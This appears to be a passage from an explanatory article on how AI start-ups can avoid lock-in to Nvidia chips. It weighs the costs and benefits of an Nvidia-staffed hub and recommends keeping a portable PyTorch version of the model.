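Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, TPUs and Trainium, which start-ups mostly rent through the companies' clouds. These chips can run models written in common AI toolkits, but programmers must completely rewrite any function written in CUDA. They can avoid some of this work with Triton, a language OpenAI released for writing fast GPU functions. The same Triton code can run on Nvidia's and AMD's chips, though it often needs tuning for each.

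AI coding agents have made all these switches cheaper. An agent can translate a function, compare its output with the original's and correct the translation until the outputs match. Agents help less when a product depends on a large specialised library with no good equivalent, as can happen in biology, or when a regulator wants evidence from real patients.

### Why both sides may still gain

The engineer's help would save the enzyme company around €21,000 and two and a half weeks, but would raise the cost of a later switch by €55,000. Even ignoring the time saved, the company gains on average if the chance that it will need to switch is below about 38%. Many start-ups will never need to, because they will close, change their product or find that Nvidia's chips are still the best choice. At the rate start-ups left the building that Roche and colleagues studied, only about 27% would remain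 after three years, although some that left continued elsewhere.

For Nvidia, one successful tenant could pay for the effort. If a tenant eventually spent €1 million a year on renting GPUs, and the cloud company spent two thirds of that on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would make a gross profit of €500,000 a year at a 75% gross margin. That would cover more than three engineers at 1.5 million kronor each. But most AI start-ups already use Nvidia's chips, so it would have made much of that profit without a hub. The hub adds to its profit only through tenants that would otherwise have chosen a rival, or that grow faster because of the help.

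Founders can keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the later difficulty of switching chips if they maintain a working plain PyTorch version of the model alongside the fast one. They can use the plain version to check any new code and run it on a rival's chips from time to time. LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, has AMD GPUs, so a Swedish start-up could ask the AI factory to help it apply for test time there. An Nvidia engineer has little reason to suggest any of this, so founders should ask for it before the work starts.
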